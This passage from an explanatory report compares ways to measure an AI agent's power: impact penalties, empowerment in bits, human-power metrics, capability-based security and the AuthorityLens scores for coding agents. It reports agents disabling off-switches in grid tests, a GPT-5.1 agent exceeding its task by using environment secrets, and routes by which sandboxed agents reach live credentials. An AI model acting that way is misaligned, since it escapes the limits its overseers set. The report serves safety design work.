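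*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise, so the theory's results about optimal policies may not carry over to trained agents. The 2019 paper had already warned that learned behaviour is rarely optimal.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Impact measures use similar mathematics to score what an action changes. Their designers wanted a robot to cross a room without breaking a vase, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. These measures usually compare the situation after an action with the situation if the agent had done nothing, and reduce the agent's reward by a penalty for the difference. Doing nothing then has an impact of zero, so these measures have the natural zero that POWER lacks.

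Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise lost options. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*A*(*s*) − *B*(*s*), 0)

*A*(*s*) is how easily the agent could reach state *s* if it had done nothing, from 0 (never) to 1 (certain), and *B*(*s*) is the same measure after the action. The basic version counts only losses. It takes the larger of *A*(*s*) − *B*(*s*) and 0, so a newly reachable state can't make up for a lost one.

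Tests of relative reachability used small grid worlds, in which a simulated agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts. In one grid, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. This penalty was at its maximum whichever way the agent pushed the box, so the agent took the short route. Relative reachability gave a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner because that made more states unreachable, so the agent took the longer route.

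The other two grids tested what the result should be compared with. In a sushi restaurant, agents that compared the present with the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. In the other grid, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Most versions that compared the present with a world where the agent had never acted collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase broke in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoided both mistakes. But doing nothing can cause harm. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, it would crash, so a penalty based on that comparison would ignore coffee spilled in the car.

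Relative reachability gives strange results in the office. Combining the 5,001 possible payments with the two possible fates of the database makes 10,002 states, all of which the agent can reach at first. Suppose neither action can be undone and delay doesn't matter. Deleting the database rules out half the states, for a score of 0.5. Making the agent's one payment rules out all but two of them, for a score of 0.9998. A payment of $1 scores the same as one of $5,000, and either scores about twice as high as losing every customer record. If the model records only whether the agent has paid, there are four states and both actions score 0.5.

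Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, and learning those weights from human feedback. If states without the records had no weight and all others had equal weight, deleting the records would rank above making a payment, because deletion would eliminate 5,001 valued states and a payment would eliminate 5,000. This order is more sensible, but it comes from the weights.

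### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and two co-authors built on relative reachability in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their method, usually shortened to AUP, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra goals used only to calculate the penalty. The agent maximises this adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

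Penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over the auxiliary goals of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best total reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing) is the best it could get after doing nothing for one step. The vertical bars mean gains count as well as losses. The number *λ* sets how cautious the agent is.

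AUP penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would miss this. If the office agent moved from the machine in version A to the one in version B, it could be penalised for the same reason.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes the main early test of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which used five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could do damage while pursuing its task: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The 30 auxiliary goals were random numbers attached to states, with no information about crates or people. An ordinary learning agent did the damage in the first three grids, and the full version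 of AUP avoided it in all five. The version of relative reachability that Turner tested failed with the off-switch and the vase. He attributed this to its baseline and to counting only losses, and expected it to pass all five with AUP's choices. A later chapter extends AUP to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

AUP needs the scaling term because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward in a goal by ten doesn't change which actions are best for it, but it makes the penalty ten times as large. Turner's first post on the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, used a quantity called the "ImpactUnit" for this scaling. In the thesis, the designer can divide the penalty either by the penalty for some mild action or by the total that the agent could achieve on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

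Neither choice produces a common unit for the office agent. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a point for each dollar kept in the account and another gives a point for each record kept in the database. Ignoring discounting, paying $5,000 has a penalty of 5,000 and deleting the database has a penalty of 40,000. Dividing by the total of 45,000 gives 0.11 and 0.89. If the first goal counts cents instead, the figures become 0.93 and 0.07, which makes paying the larger impact. If the mild action is a $1 payment, the $5,000 payment is 5,000 units whether the goal counts dollars or cents, but the deletion is 40,000 units with dollars and 400 with cents. Dividing both penalties by the same number can't change which is larger, so the scale doesn't determine how much one goal should count against another. Turner's tests avoided the problem by giving every auxiliary goal rewards between 0 and 1. This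 is a reasonable convention for random goals, but it doesn't establish how many records are worth a dollar.

A contributor to the online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suspected that no impact measure could be useful without relying on human values, but didn't think this mattered much. On that view, designing an impact measure only has to be easier than teaching an AI everything people value, and a broad sample of things people care about might be enough for the auxiliary goals. Such a sample could make an agent more careful, but the accuracy of any comparison between paying money and deleting records would depend on how well the sample weighted money and records.

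More recent methods still compare against a baseline but change what they measure. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares the value of acting with the value of doing nothing for one step, but penalises only harmful changes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the rate of harm relative to a chosen reference action, which can be something other than doing nothing.

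*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious alternative. The method drops the scaling term and adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent works, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. In the paper's tests, the rate of unwanted outcomes stayed close to the chosen target. A company could use this method without knowing how much power its agent has, but it would have to rate how bad each outcome is from 0 to 1, which includes deciding how a lost database compares with a wrong payment.

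## Can powers be compared in bits?

POWER and the impact measures need a set of goals or values, and their scores change with the set. Empowerment uses no goals. It treats an agent's actions as signals to the world and measures, in bits, how much information can get through. Payments, deletions and messages can all carry information, so they all have a score in the same unit.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single quantity that could measure how good a situation is for any creature, real or simulated. The sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account each measure this for one species. Klyubin et al. asked whether these could "be unified", and answered that all three give the creature more options. Sugar lets the bacterium live long enough to reach more places, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates,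 and money gives the person more opportunities.

### Channel capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely things takes three such questions, because each answer halves the number of possibilities, so learning which one it is gives 3 bits. For *n* equally likely things, it gives log₂ *n* bits, where log₂ *n* is the power of 2 that equals *n*.

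A channel is anything that connects what a sender does to what a receiver gets. Suppose a switch in one room controls a lamp in another. If the lamp always matches the switch, each setting can convey 1 bit. If the lamp fails to match 11 percent of the time, each setting can convey about half a bit. If it fails to match half the time, watching it reveals nothing about the switch.

The general formula for what gets through is called mutual information:

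*I*(*X*; *Y*) = sum over all *x* and *y* of *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*) × log₂ [*p*(*y*|*x*) / *p*(*y*)]

Here *p*(*x*) is how often the sender sends *x*, *p*(*y*|*x*) is the chance that *y* arrives when the sender sends *x*, and *p*(*y*) is how often *y* arrives overall. If sending *x* makes no difference to what arrives, the fraction in brackets is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel. Someone who never touches a lamp's switch conveys nothing with it, even if the lamp works perfectly. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any pattern of sending can achieve, so it depends only on the channel.

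Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's next *n* actions to what its sensors register after the last of them. It is zero if nothing the agent does affects what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the definition covers only potential influence, so an agent can have a high score without ever using that influence. This matches the idea of power as what an agent is able to bring about. When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains.

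### The office agent in bits

Each of the office agent's actions has only one possible result, so its scores can be calculated by counting. The table's entry for running code is based on a machine with a one-megabyte disk.

| Power | Different results | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | 2 | 1 |
| Paying money | 5,001 | 12.3 |
| Sending a message | 27^1,000 | 4,755 |
| Running code, version A | 2^8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |

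Unlike POWER, a measure in bits has a true zero and adds up across independent powers. An agent that can delete, pay and send has 2 × 5,001 × 27^1,000 combined results, or 4,768 bits, which is the sum of the three scores. Where powers overlap, as in version B, counting the results of the whole set avoids counting any of them twice. A company could therefore set a budget in bits and subtract from it.

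The budget would be useless, though. With 100 bits, an agent could be allowed to delete a hundred customer databases but not to send a 22-character message. Raising its payment limit from $5,000 to $5 million would use 10 bits, about the same as adding two characters to a message. Letting it choose a recipient from a billion addresses would use 30 bits, or roughly six characters, though a company whose agent can leak customer data would care a great deal about who receives it.

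These results follow from the definition of empowerment, which depends on how many outcomes an agent can choose among. Deletion offers only two, however much the company loses. If the agent could delete any selection of records, its score would rise from 1 bit to 40,000, but the worst it could do would not change. Moving the agent's code from the isolated machine to the one with the stored credentials makes running code far more dangerous, but adds only 4,768 bits to a score of 8,000,000, an increase of 0.06 percent.

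Klyubin and colleagues did not design empowerment to measure importance. They describe an agent that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash and see it. If simulated evolution favoured empowerment, the agent would keep both the flash and its eyes, whether or not the flash was useful.

Klyubin and colleagues also saw that someone has to decide which results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the book open at the same place, but the two actions feel different to the reader. They count only the differences that the agent's own sensors can register, so the office agent's score depends on its receipts. If the payment system reports only whether a payment went through, a $1 payment looks the same as a $5,000 one, and paying is worth 1 bit. If the mail server reports only that a message went out, sending is worth 1 bit too. A company could lower the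 scores by hiding receipts, without taking away any power. Later researchers often count states of the world instead of sensor readings, which avoids the problem with receipts, but someone still has to decide which states count as different, as with POWER.

Even if bits don't track importance, they might track usefulness. Salge and co-authors conjectured that empowerment helps an agent with a wide range of tasks. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this. If the number of states is finite and the possible rewards are spread evenly over them, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a goal that the agent learns later. If the rewards are uneven, a state with high empowerment may offer no such ability. A company that cares about its customer records and not about patterns on a disk has very uneven rewards. When states vary continuously, empowerment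 can grow without limit while the ability to adapt becomes arbitrarily small.

### Estimating empowerment from text

Nobody can list all the results that an agent browsing the web could bring about, so Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated "effective empowerment", the information that an agent's actual actions carry into later states. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker at the top of a mountain. The hiker has potential empowerment because many trails lead down, and effective empowerment comes from actually taking different trails.

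Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, takes three texts at a time from records of an agent's runs: what the agent saw, what it did, and what it saw a random number of steps later. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for different descriptions of the same situation. EELMA then learns to pick the true later observation out of a batch, once using only the earlier observation and once using the action as well. The average difference between the scores on these two tasks estimates how much knowing the action helps predict what the agent sees later.

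The researchers checked EELMA on two text games small enough for direct counting, the Tower of Hanoi and a grid with boxes. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values, where 1 means identical rankings. After a language model reworded the observations, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits in the grid and EELMA by 0.05. Without instructions to reason step by step, agents had less empowerment in the grid, 0.01 bits instead of 0.19, and performed worse.

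A harder test used WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of websites, and four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the sites, empowerment had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with a performance reward that shrinks the longer a task takes. There was almost no correlation on the fourth, an online shop where agents also had to reason about prices. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen had a high empowerment score partly because it visited outside websites in 40 percent of its runs. In a separate customer-service test, EELMA ranked three sizes of Qwen model in the right order on airline tasks but in the wrong order on retail tasks. The smaller models invented invalid commands for the retail system, and EELMA counted the variety of error messages as influence.

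Bits from different WebArena sites are hard to compare. Across all four sites together, the correlation between bits and reward was only 0.39, though this was still higher than for simpler statistics such as the variety of pages visited. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.71 bits on the Reddit copy and 0.46 on the shop's administration pages, yet it earned less reward on the Reddit copy.

Within one site, the estimates could identify an important moment. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when agents typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when they typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error.) A jump like this could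 alert a company that an agent has found stored credentials.

But effective empowerment is a poor measure of what an agent could do. An office agent that always deletes the database at the first opportunity scores zero for doing so, because anyone who knew the situation could predict the result. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it scores one bit. Song and colleagues also note that their measure doesn't capture influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is how most messages have their effect.

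### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure in bits that counts attainable goals instead of distinguishable results. They apply the measure to humans because they want AI systems to protect people's power, but the formula works for any agent whose behaviour one can model.

Each goal is a set of states in which the goal has been met. For each goal *g*, *C*(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's individual power is:

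*I* = log₂ [sum over all goals *g* of *C*(*g*)^*ζ*]

Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of individual power. *C*(*g*) comes from a model of how the person actually behaves, so it doesn't assume perfect choices. A very long list of options can reduce individual power because people choose badly from it, while empowerment would keep rising with every extra option.

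Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms. Four of them together mean that power must come from adding up some function of each *C*(*g*):

- The names of the goals don't matter.
- Making any goal more attainable increases power.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

A fifth axiom favors reliability by requiring power to increase when a less attainable goal loses some probability and a more attainable one gains the same amount. Under the sixth, delaying all goals equally must not change the ranking, which forces the function to be a power of *C*(*g*) with an exponent *ζ* above 1. Under the last, the power in two unconnected situations must add up, which produces the logarithm. The axioms for *C*(*g*) itself are looser, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest formula that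 satisfies them.

The exponent *ζ* determines how much reliability counts. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes give a sum of 2 whatever the exponent. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes, each with probability 1/2, so their sum is 4 × (1/2)^*ζ*. With an exponent of 1, the two choices would tie. With an exponent of 2, the certain outcomes are worth 1 bit and the coin tosses are worth 0 bits.

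The axioms allow any exponent above 1, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 for reasons of symmetry. A person who fully controls which of *k* outcomes happens has log₂ *k* bits of power. If all *k* are equally likely whatever the person does, an exponent of 2 gives minus log₂ *k* bits, the same amount with the opposite sign.

The choice of the exponent *ζ* can decide which of the office agent's powers is greater. Suppose the company lists two goals for the database, keeping it and erasing it, and the agent can achieve either with certainty. The company also lists eight goals for messages, such as getting a supplier to confirm a delivery date, and the agent achieves each one half the time. Ignoring delay, the power to delete measures 1 bit and the power to send measures log₂ [8 × (1/2)^*ζ*], or 3 − *ζ* bits. Sending is therefore the greater power if *ζ* is 1.5, the two are equal if it is 2, and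 deleting is greater if it is 3.

The list of goals matters as much as the exponent. Splitting each of the eight message goals into two equally attainable ones would add one bit to the measured power to send a message. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and consider making every possible state a goal so that nobody has to draw up a list. For the office agent, the power to send a message would then again measure thousands of bits.

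The axiom about names also creates a difficulty for a company, because losing every customer record and paying one invoice must count equally if they are equally attainable. This is reasonable for a measure of people's freedom that shouldn't judge what they want, but it prevents a company from giving extra weight to the results it fears most.

### How the measures are related

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity. Goal revelation is how many bits an observer could learn, by watching what happens, about which goal a person is pursuing. They proved this chain of bounds:

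floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information is the amount of information the person's actual actions carry into the course of events. Empowerment is the maximum of this amount over all possible behaviour, so directed information can't exceed it. Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

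The floor exists because someone who reliably attains their goals gives them away. If there are *N* equally likely goals, no two of which can be met together, an observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal came about. With an exponent of 1 and no discount for delay, the guess is wrong at most as often as the person fails. If *P* is the average chance of failure, the floor is:

floor = log₂ *N* − *h*(*P*) − *P* log₂(*N* − 1)

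Here *h*(*P*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the person succeeds. The floor is zero if *P* is so high that the observer might do no better than guessing at random. With two goals and a 10 percent chance of failure, the floor is 0.53 bits.

Two counterexamples show that the bounds don't work in the other direction. In one, a person has four possible goals, a board of seven switches and three steps in which to act. A robot can either make the switches work and block the goals, or make the goals reachable and freeze the switches. If the switches work, the person has eight options at each step (flip one of the seven or do nothing), so their empowerment is 9 bits, but they can't attain any goal. If the goals are reachable, the person can attain any of them for certain, but only 13 courses of events are possible (reaching one of four goals at one of three steps, or reaching none), so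 their empowerment is 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore make the switches work and block the goals.

The other counterexample has two goals and a control panel. When the panel works, the person gets the intended result 90 percent of the time and otherwise a failure that reveals nothing. If someone swaps the wires, the person gets the wrong result 90 percent of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can identify the goal equally well in both cases, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits either way, even though the person never attains the goal with the wires swapped.

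Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed these cases to make the measures disagree, so they also ran simulations in 1,000 random environments. Each environment had 50 states, and in every state a person chose among eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8 percent of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor were highest in the same state in 41.8 percent.

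The researchers compare this to a coin flip, which makes the agreement sound weaker than it was. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 percent of the time. Any two of the measures also ranked about 79 to 88 percent of pairs of states in the same order. But the set-up made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any wires. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and an office has far more than eight actions.

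The simulations also show that measuring two things in bits doesn't make them comparable. Across the same states, individual power averaged 1.23 bits and empowerment 0.59. A company that scored one agent by individual power and another by empowerment could not compare the results.

The chain helps somewhat in choosing a measure. Showing that people can still get what they want from a system requires measuring attainment, which means choosing a list of goals and an exponent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that high scores on the other measures don't guarantee attainment. For limiting an agent, a low empowerment score rules out reliable control over a large number of different outcomes, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent safe. The office agent can erase 40,000 customer records with a single bit of empowerment. Only a score of zero would show that an agent can't affect any of the results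 in the model.

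## Can authority be compared by what an agent could bring about?

Empowerment measures how many different results an agent can choose among, which is why a megabyte of scratch files scored far higher than a customer database. Comparing the results themselves avoids this problem. If one agent can bring about everything another can and something else as well, it has more authority, regardless of how anyone values the individual results. This comparison requires a reliable way to trace what an agent can reach, which computer scientists in capability-based security have worked on for decades.

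### Capabilities

In the 1960s, computers began running many people's programs at the same time, so each program had to be kept away from the others' data. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Dennis and Van Horn of MIT proposed giving every computation a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and states what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not change it. (The word has a narrower meaning here than in talk of an AI model's "capabilities", which are the things the model is good at.)

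*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes a capability as a reference that identifies an object, gives permission to use it, and provides the means of doing so. Nobody can forge such a reference, so a program that knows an object's address in memory still can't use the object without a genuine one. A program can only start out with the reference, create the object itself, or receive the reference from another program that already has it. An analyst can therefore trace where a program's access came from and where it could spread.

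Most systems check a program's requests against what its user may do. Miller shows how this affects the authority a program needs by comparing two Unix commands that can copy a file. *cp* receives the names of two files as text and opens the files itself, so it needs authority over every file its user might name. When *cat* is used for copying, it produces the same result but receives the two files already opened, so it needs authority over only those two.

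Under the principle of least authority, each program should get only the authority it needs to do its job. A solitaire game might need to save scores in one file. On a conventional system it runs with all its user's authority, so an attacker who took over the game could delete the user's files or search their email. Miller adds that the authority a program needs changes as it runs, so a fixed list will usually be too broad or too narrow. He recommends granting authority along with each request.

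Ambient authority is authority that a program has simply because of where it runs, and AI agents often have a lot of it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes agents whose tools inherit passwords, network access and system privileges from the machine they run on. In one of Goel's tests, an agent based on GPT-5.1 could run commands on a machine that stored secrets in its environment variables, settings that any program on the machine can read. Without added protections, the agent went beyond its task in all ten runs. Version B of the office agent has the same weakness because of its stored credentials.

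### From permissions to authority

Miller illustrates the difference between permission and authority with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to change the system's password file, and Bob has permission only to talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to change the file without having permission to change it himself. Goel describes a similar case for software agents. An agent confined to a sealed-off environment may still be able to start an automated process that tests and releases software, and that process may run with the credentials for a company's live systems.

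Looking up Bob's current permissions is easy, but it would miss the route through Alice. Working out exactly what Bob could eventually bring about is intractable, because it depends on how every program along the way will behave. Miller therefore recommends calculating upper limits, which are sets that certainly contain everything Bob could do and perhaps some things he couldn't:

eventual authority ⊆ limit based on behaviour ⊆ limit based on permissions alone

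The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The widest limit rests on the assumption that any program Bob can reach, directly or through others, might do anything its own permissions allow. The middle limit is tighter because it is based partly on what some of those programs are known to do. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal definitions of these limits for a small programming language.

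The office agent's payment limit shows why the payment software's behaviour matters. Suppose the software can access the company's whole bank account but rejects any request from the agent that is above $5,000 or to an unapproved payee. Permissions alone suggest that the agent might be able to empty the account, but the software's checks limit it to $5,000 per request, and only to approved payees.

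Setting a limit is harder for messages, because the office agent can write to any outside address. A limit based on permissions alone would include whatever anyone with an inbox could do, so sending messages would outrank every other power. A tighter limit requires knowing which requests the recipients would refuse, and a company can't inspect its suppliers' staff the way it can inspect its payment software.

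Limits on behaviour can also make authority temporary. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro reject the belief that capabilities cannot be revoked. In one method, described in Miller's dissertation, Alice gives Bob a forwarding program instead of direct access to an object. The program passes on Bob's requests until Alice switches it off. A company could give an agent access to its payment system this way and end the access when an invoice is paid.

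### Ranking agents by inclusion

Let *E*(*X*) be the set of outcomes that agent *X* can bring about. Agent *Y* has at least as much authority as agent *X* if:

*E*(*X*) ⊆ *E*(*Y*)

This is the partial order used earlier to rank sets of permissions, now applied to what those permissions lead to. It requires no weights, and it still doesn't rank paying against deleting.

The power to run code ranks differently when the company moves the code to another machine. In version A, it ranks neither above nor below the other three powers, but in version B it ranks above all three together. A ranking based on the list of permissions would not show this change.

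In version A, inclusion still leaves 55 of the 120 pairs of permission sets unranked. In version B, all eight sets that include running code give the agent the same authority and rank above the eight sets that don't, so only 9 pairs remain unranked. The ranking is more complete in version B because permission to run code brings all the other permissions with it, but this is not an improvement for the company. An owner could give every agent a clear rank by storing more credentials on the shared machine.

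Inclusion is less sensitive than the counting measures to how outcomes are described. Splitting "pay the supplier" into 5,000 possible amounts doesn't rank a paying agent above a deleting agent, because the deleting agent can still bring about an outcome that the paying agent can't. More detail can, however, leave two agents unranked. Suppose one agent can pay only supplier A, and another can pay only supplier B and delete the database. On a list with the entries "pay" and "delete", the second agent ranks higher. If the list has a separate entry for paying each supplier, neither agent's outcomes include the other's. But added detail can't reverse a ranking, because an agent that lacks an outcome also lacks every part of it.

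Comparing the upper limits on two agents' authority does not reliably rank them. Even if everything agent *X* might be able to do falls within what agent *Y* might be able to do, *X* could have more authority, because *Y*'s limit may be much too generous. A reliable ranking compares an upper limit for *X* with outcomes that *Y* has been shown to reach. For instance, a test in which a program on the version B machine makes a payment, deletes a copy of the database and sends a message would show that running code there includes all three powers.

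### Can anyone compute what an agent could come to do?

Permissions can change while a system is running. An agent might create a new program, give it access to a file, and let that program pass the access on. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could determine what permissions could result from such changes.

Their model records permissions in a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something it might access, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that item. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out simple steps such as adding a right, removing one, or creating a new row or column. The safety question is whether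 any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it before.

No algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof shows that the table can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each user in the table stands for one square of the tape and "owns" the user that stands for the next square. Rights in the table represent the tape's symbols and the machine's state, and commands carry out the machine's steps. Harrison and colleagues arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could determine whether any set of permissions is safe could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

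The question can still be decided in particular cases. If every command performs only a single step, an algorithm can decide it, although Harrison and colleagues called such systems "not terribly realistic". (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 paper's proof about how hard this case is.) If commands can't create new users or objects, an algorithm can also decide it, but would probably take exponential time. Miller complains that people often misread the theorem as meaning that nobody can ever decide whether permissions are safe. In his view, it shows only that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules under which nobody can decide this.

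Other rules make the question simple. As the computer scientist Matt Bishop recounts in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system, also in 1976, for which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. Their approach became the take-grant model, which Bishop (1988), in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains and extends. It represents a system as a network of points joined by arrows, and each arrow carries one or more rights. Only four rules can change the network:

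- Take: if *x* has the "take" right over *y*, *x* can acquire any right that *y* has over *z*.
- Grant: if *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has over *z*.
- Create: *x* can make a new point and have any rights over it.
- Remove: *x* can give up rights that it has over another point.

The office agent's two machines fit this model. In version B, the agent has the take right over the machine, and the machine has the right to pay from the company's account, so the agent can get the right to pay by using the take rule once. In version A, the machine has no rights over the account, so the agent cannot get the right to pay this way. An algorithm can check for such routes quickly, even in a large network where users can create any number of new points. The speed depends on permissions changing only by the four rules, so a company whose software changes them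 in other ways would need a different analysis.

Bishop also points out that information can move without any transfer of rights. Someone who can't open a document may learn its contents because a colleague shows it to them. The model has a separate set of rules for tracing these routes. An agent that reads customer records and writes emails could send someone the records without giving them permission to read the database.

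### Counting what an attacker could use

Since inclusion leaves many agents unranked, one alternative is to count outcomes. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) was an early attempt to measure something similar for software in general. It defined a system's attack surface by the resources an attacker could use against it: its methods (operations that someone can call), its channels (such as open network connections) and its data. It did not count all resources equally, because some can do more damage or take less effort to exploit.

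*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) keeps separate totals for three kinds of resource (methods, channels and data) and doesn't add them together. Suppose one program scores 30 for methods, 2 for channels and 10 for data, and a second scores 20, 2 and 8. The first has the larger attack surface on any reasonable view. If the second scored 15 for data instead of 8, the first would be higher for methods and the second for data, and the owner would have to decide which mattered more. Keeping the totals separate makes this decision visible, but the totals themselves still depend on judgement, because someone has to rate the damage that each method could do.

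### AuthorityLens

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counted outcomes for three AI coding agents, which write and run software: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Each has several modes with different permissions and approval rules, making 13 configurations in all.

The researchers first listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file, changing a row in a database, sending an email or releasing a new version of an application. Each entry specifies a result but not the method. For example, an agent counts as having released a new version only if it changes the running application, so updating the source code isn't enough. The researchers then studied the agents' source code and ran controlled experiments to find out which participants could bring about each outcome.

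The basic unit of the analysis is the minimal coalition, a group of participants who can together bring about an outcome but would fail if any member dropped out. A participant can be the main AI assistant, the human user, an AI reviewer or another agent that the assistant starts. In the paper's example, a bank wants to compensate a client. If a case handler can make the payment alone, the handler is a minimal coalition. If a reviewer has to approve the payment, the minimal coalition is the handler and the reviewer. If nobody has access to the payment system, there is no minimal coalition.

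Chen and colleagues calculate three measures from these coalitions:

System Authority = *r* / *n*

Authority Separation = (1/*r*) × sum of *m*(*x*) over the *r* reachable outcomes

Principal Authority of *p* = (1/*n*) × sum of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over all *n* outcomes

Here *n* is the number of outcomes on the list, and *r* is the number that the system can bring about. For an outcome *x*, *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition that can bring it about, and *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes participant *p*. System Authority is therefore the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about, and Authority Separation is the average number of participants needed. Principal Authority gives a participant a full point for an outcome it can bring about alone, half a point if it needs one partner, a third if it needs two, and nothing if it can't contribute.

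In Codex's "Ask" mode, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. The remaining two are out of reach. Its Principal Authority is:

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

The table gives the results for all 13 configurations. Two pairs of modes have identical results and share a row.

| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Needing one participant | Needing two | Needing three | Average needed | Assistant's score |
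|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default, with AI review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
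| Gemini Auto-edit, with AI review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo, with AI review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
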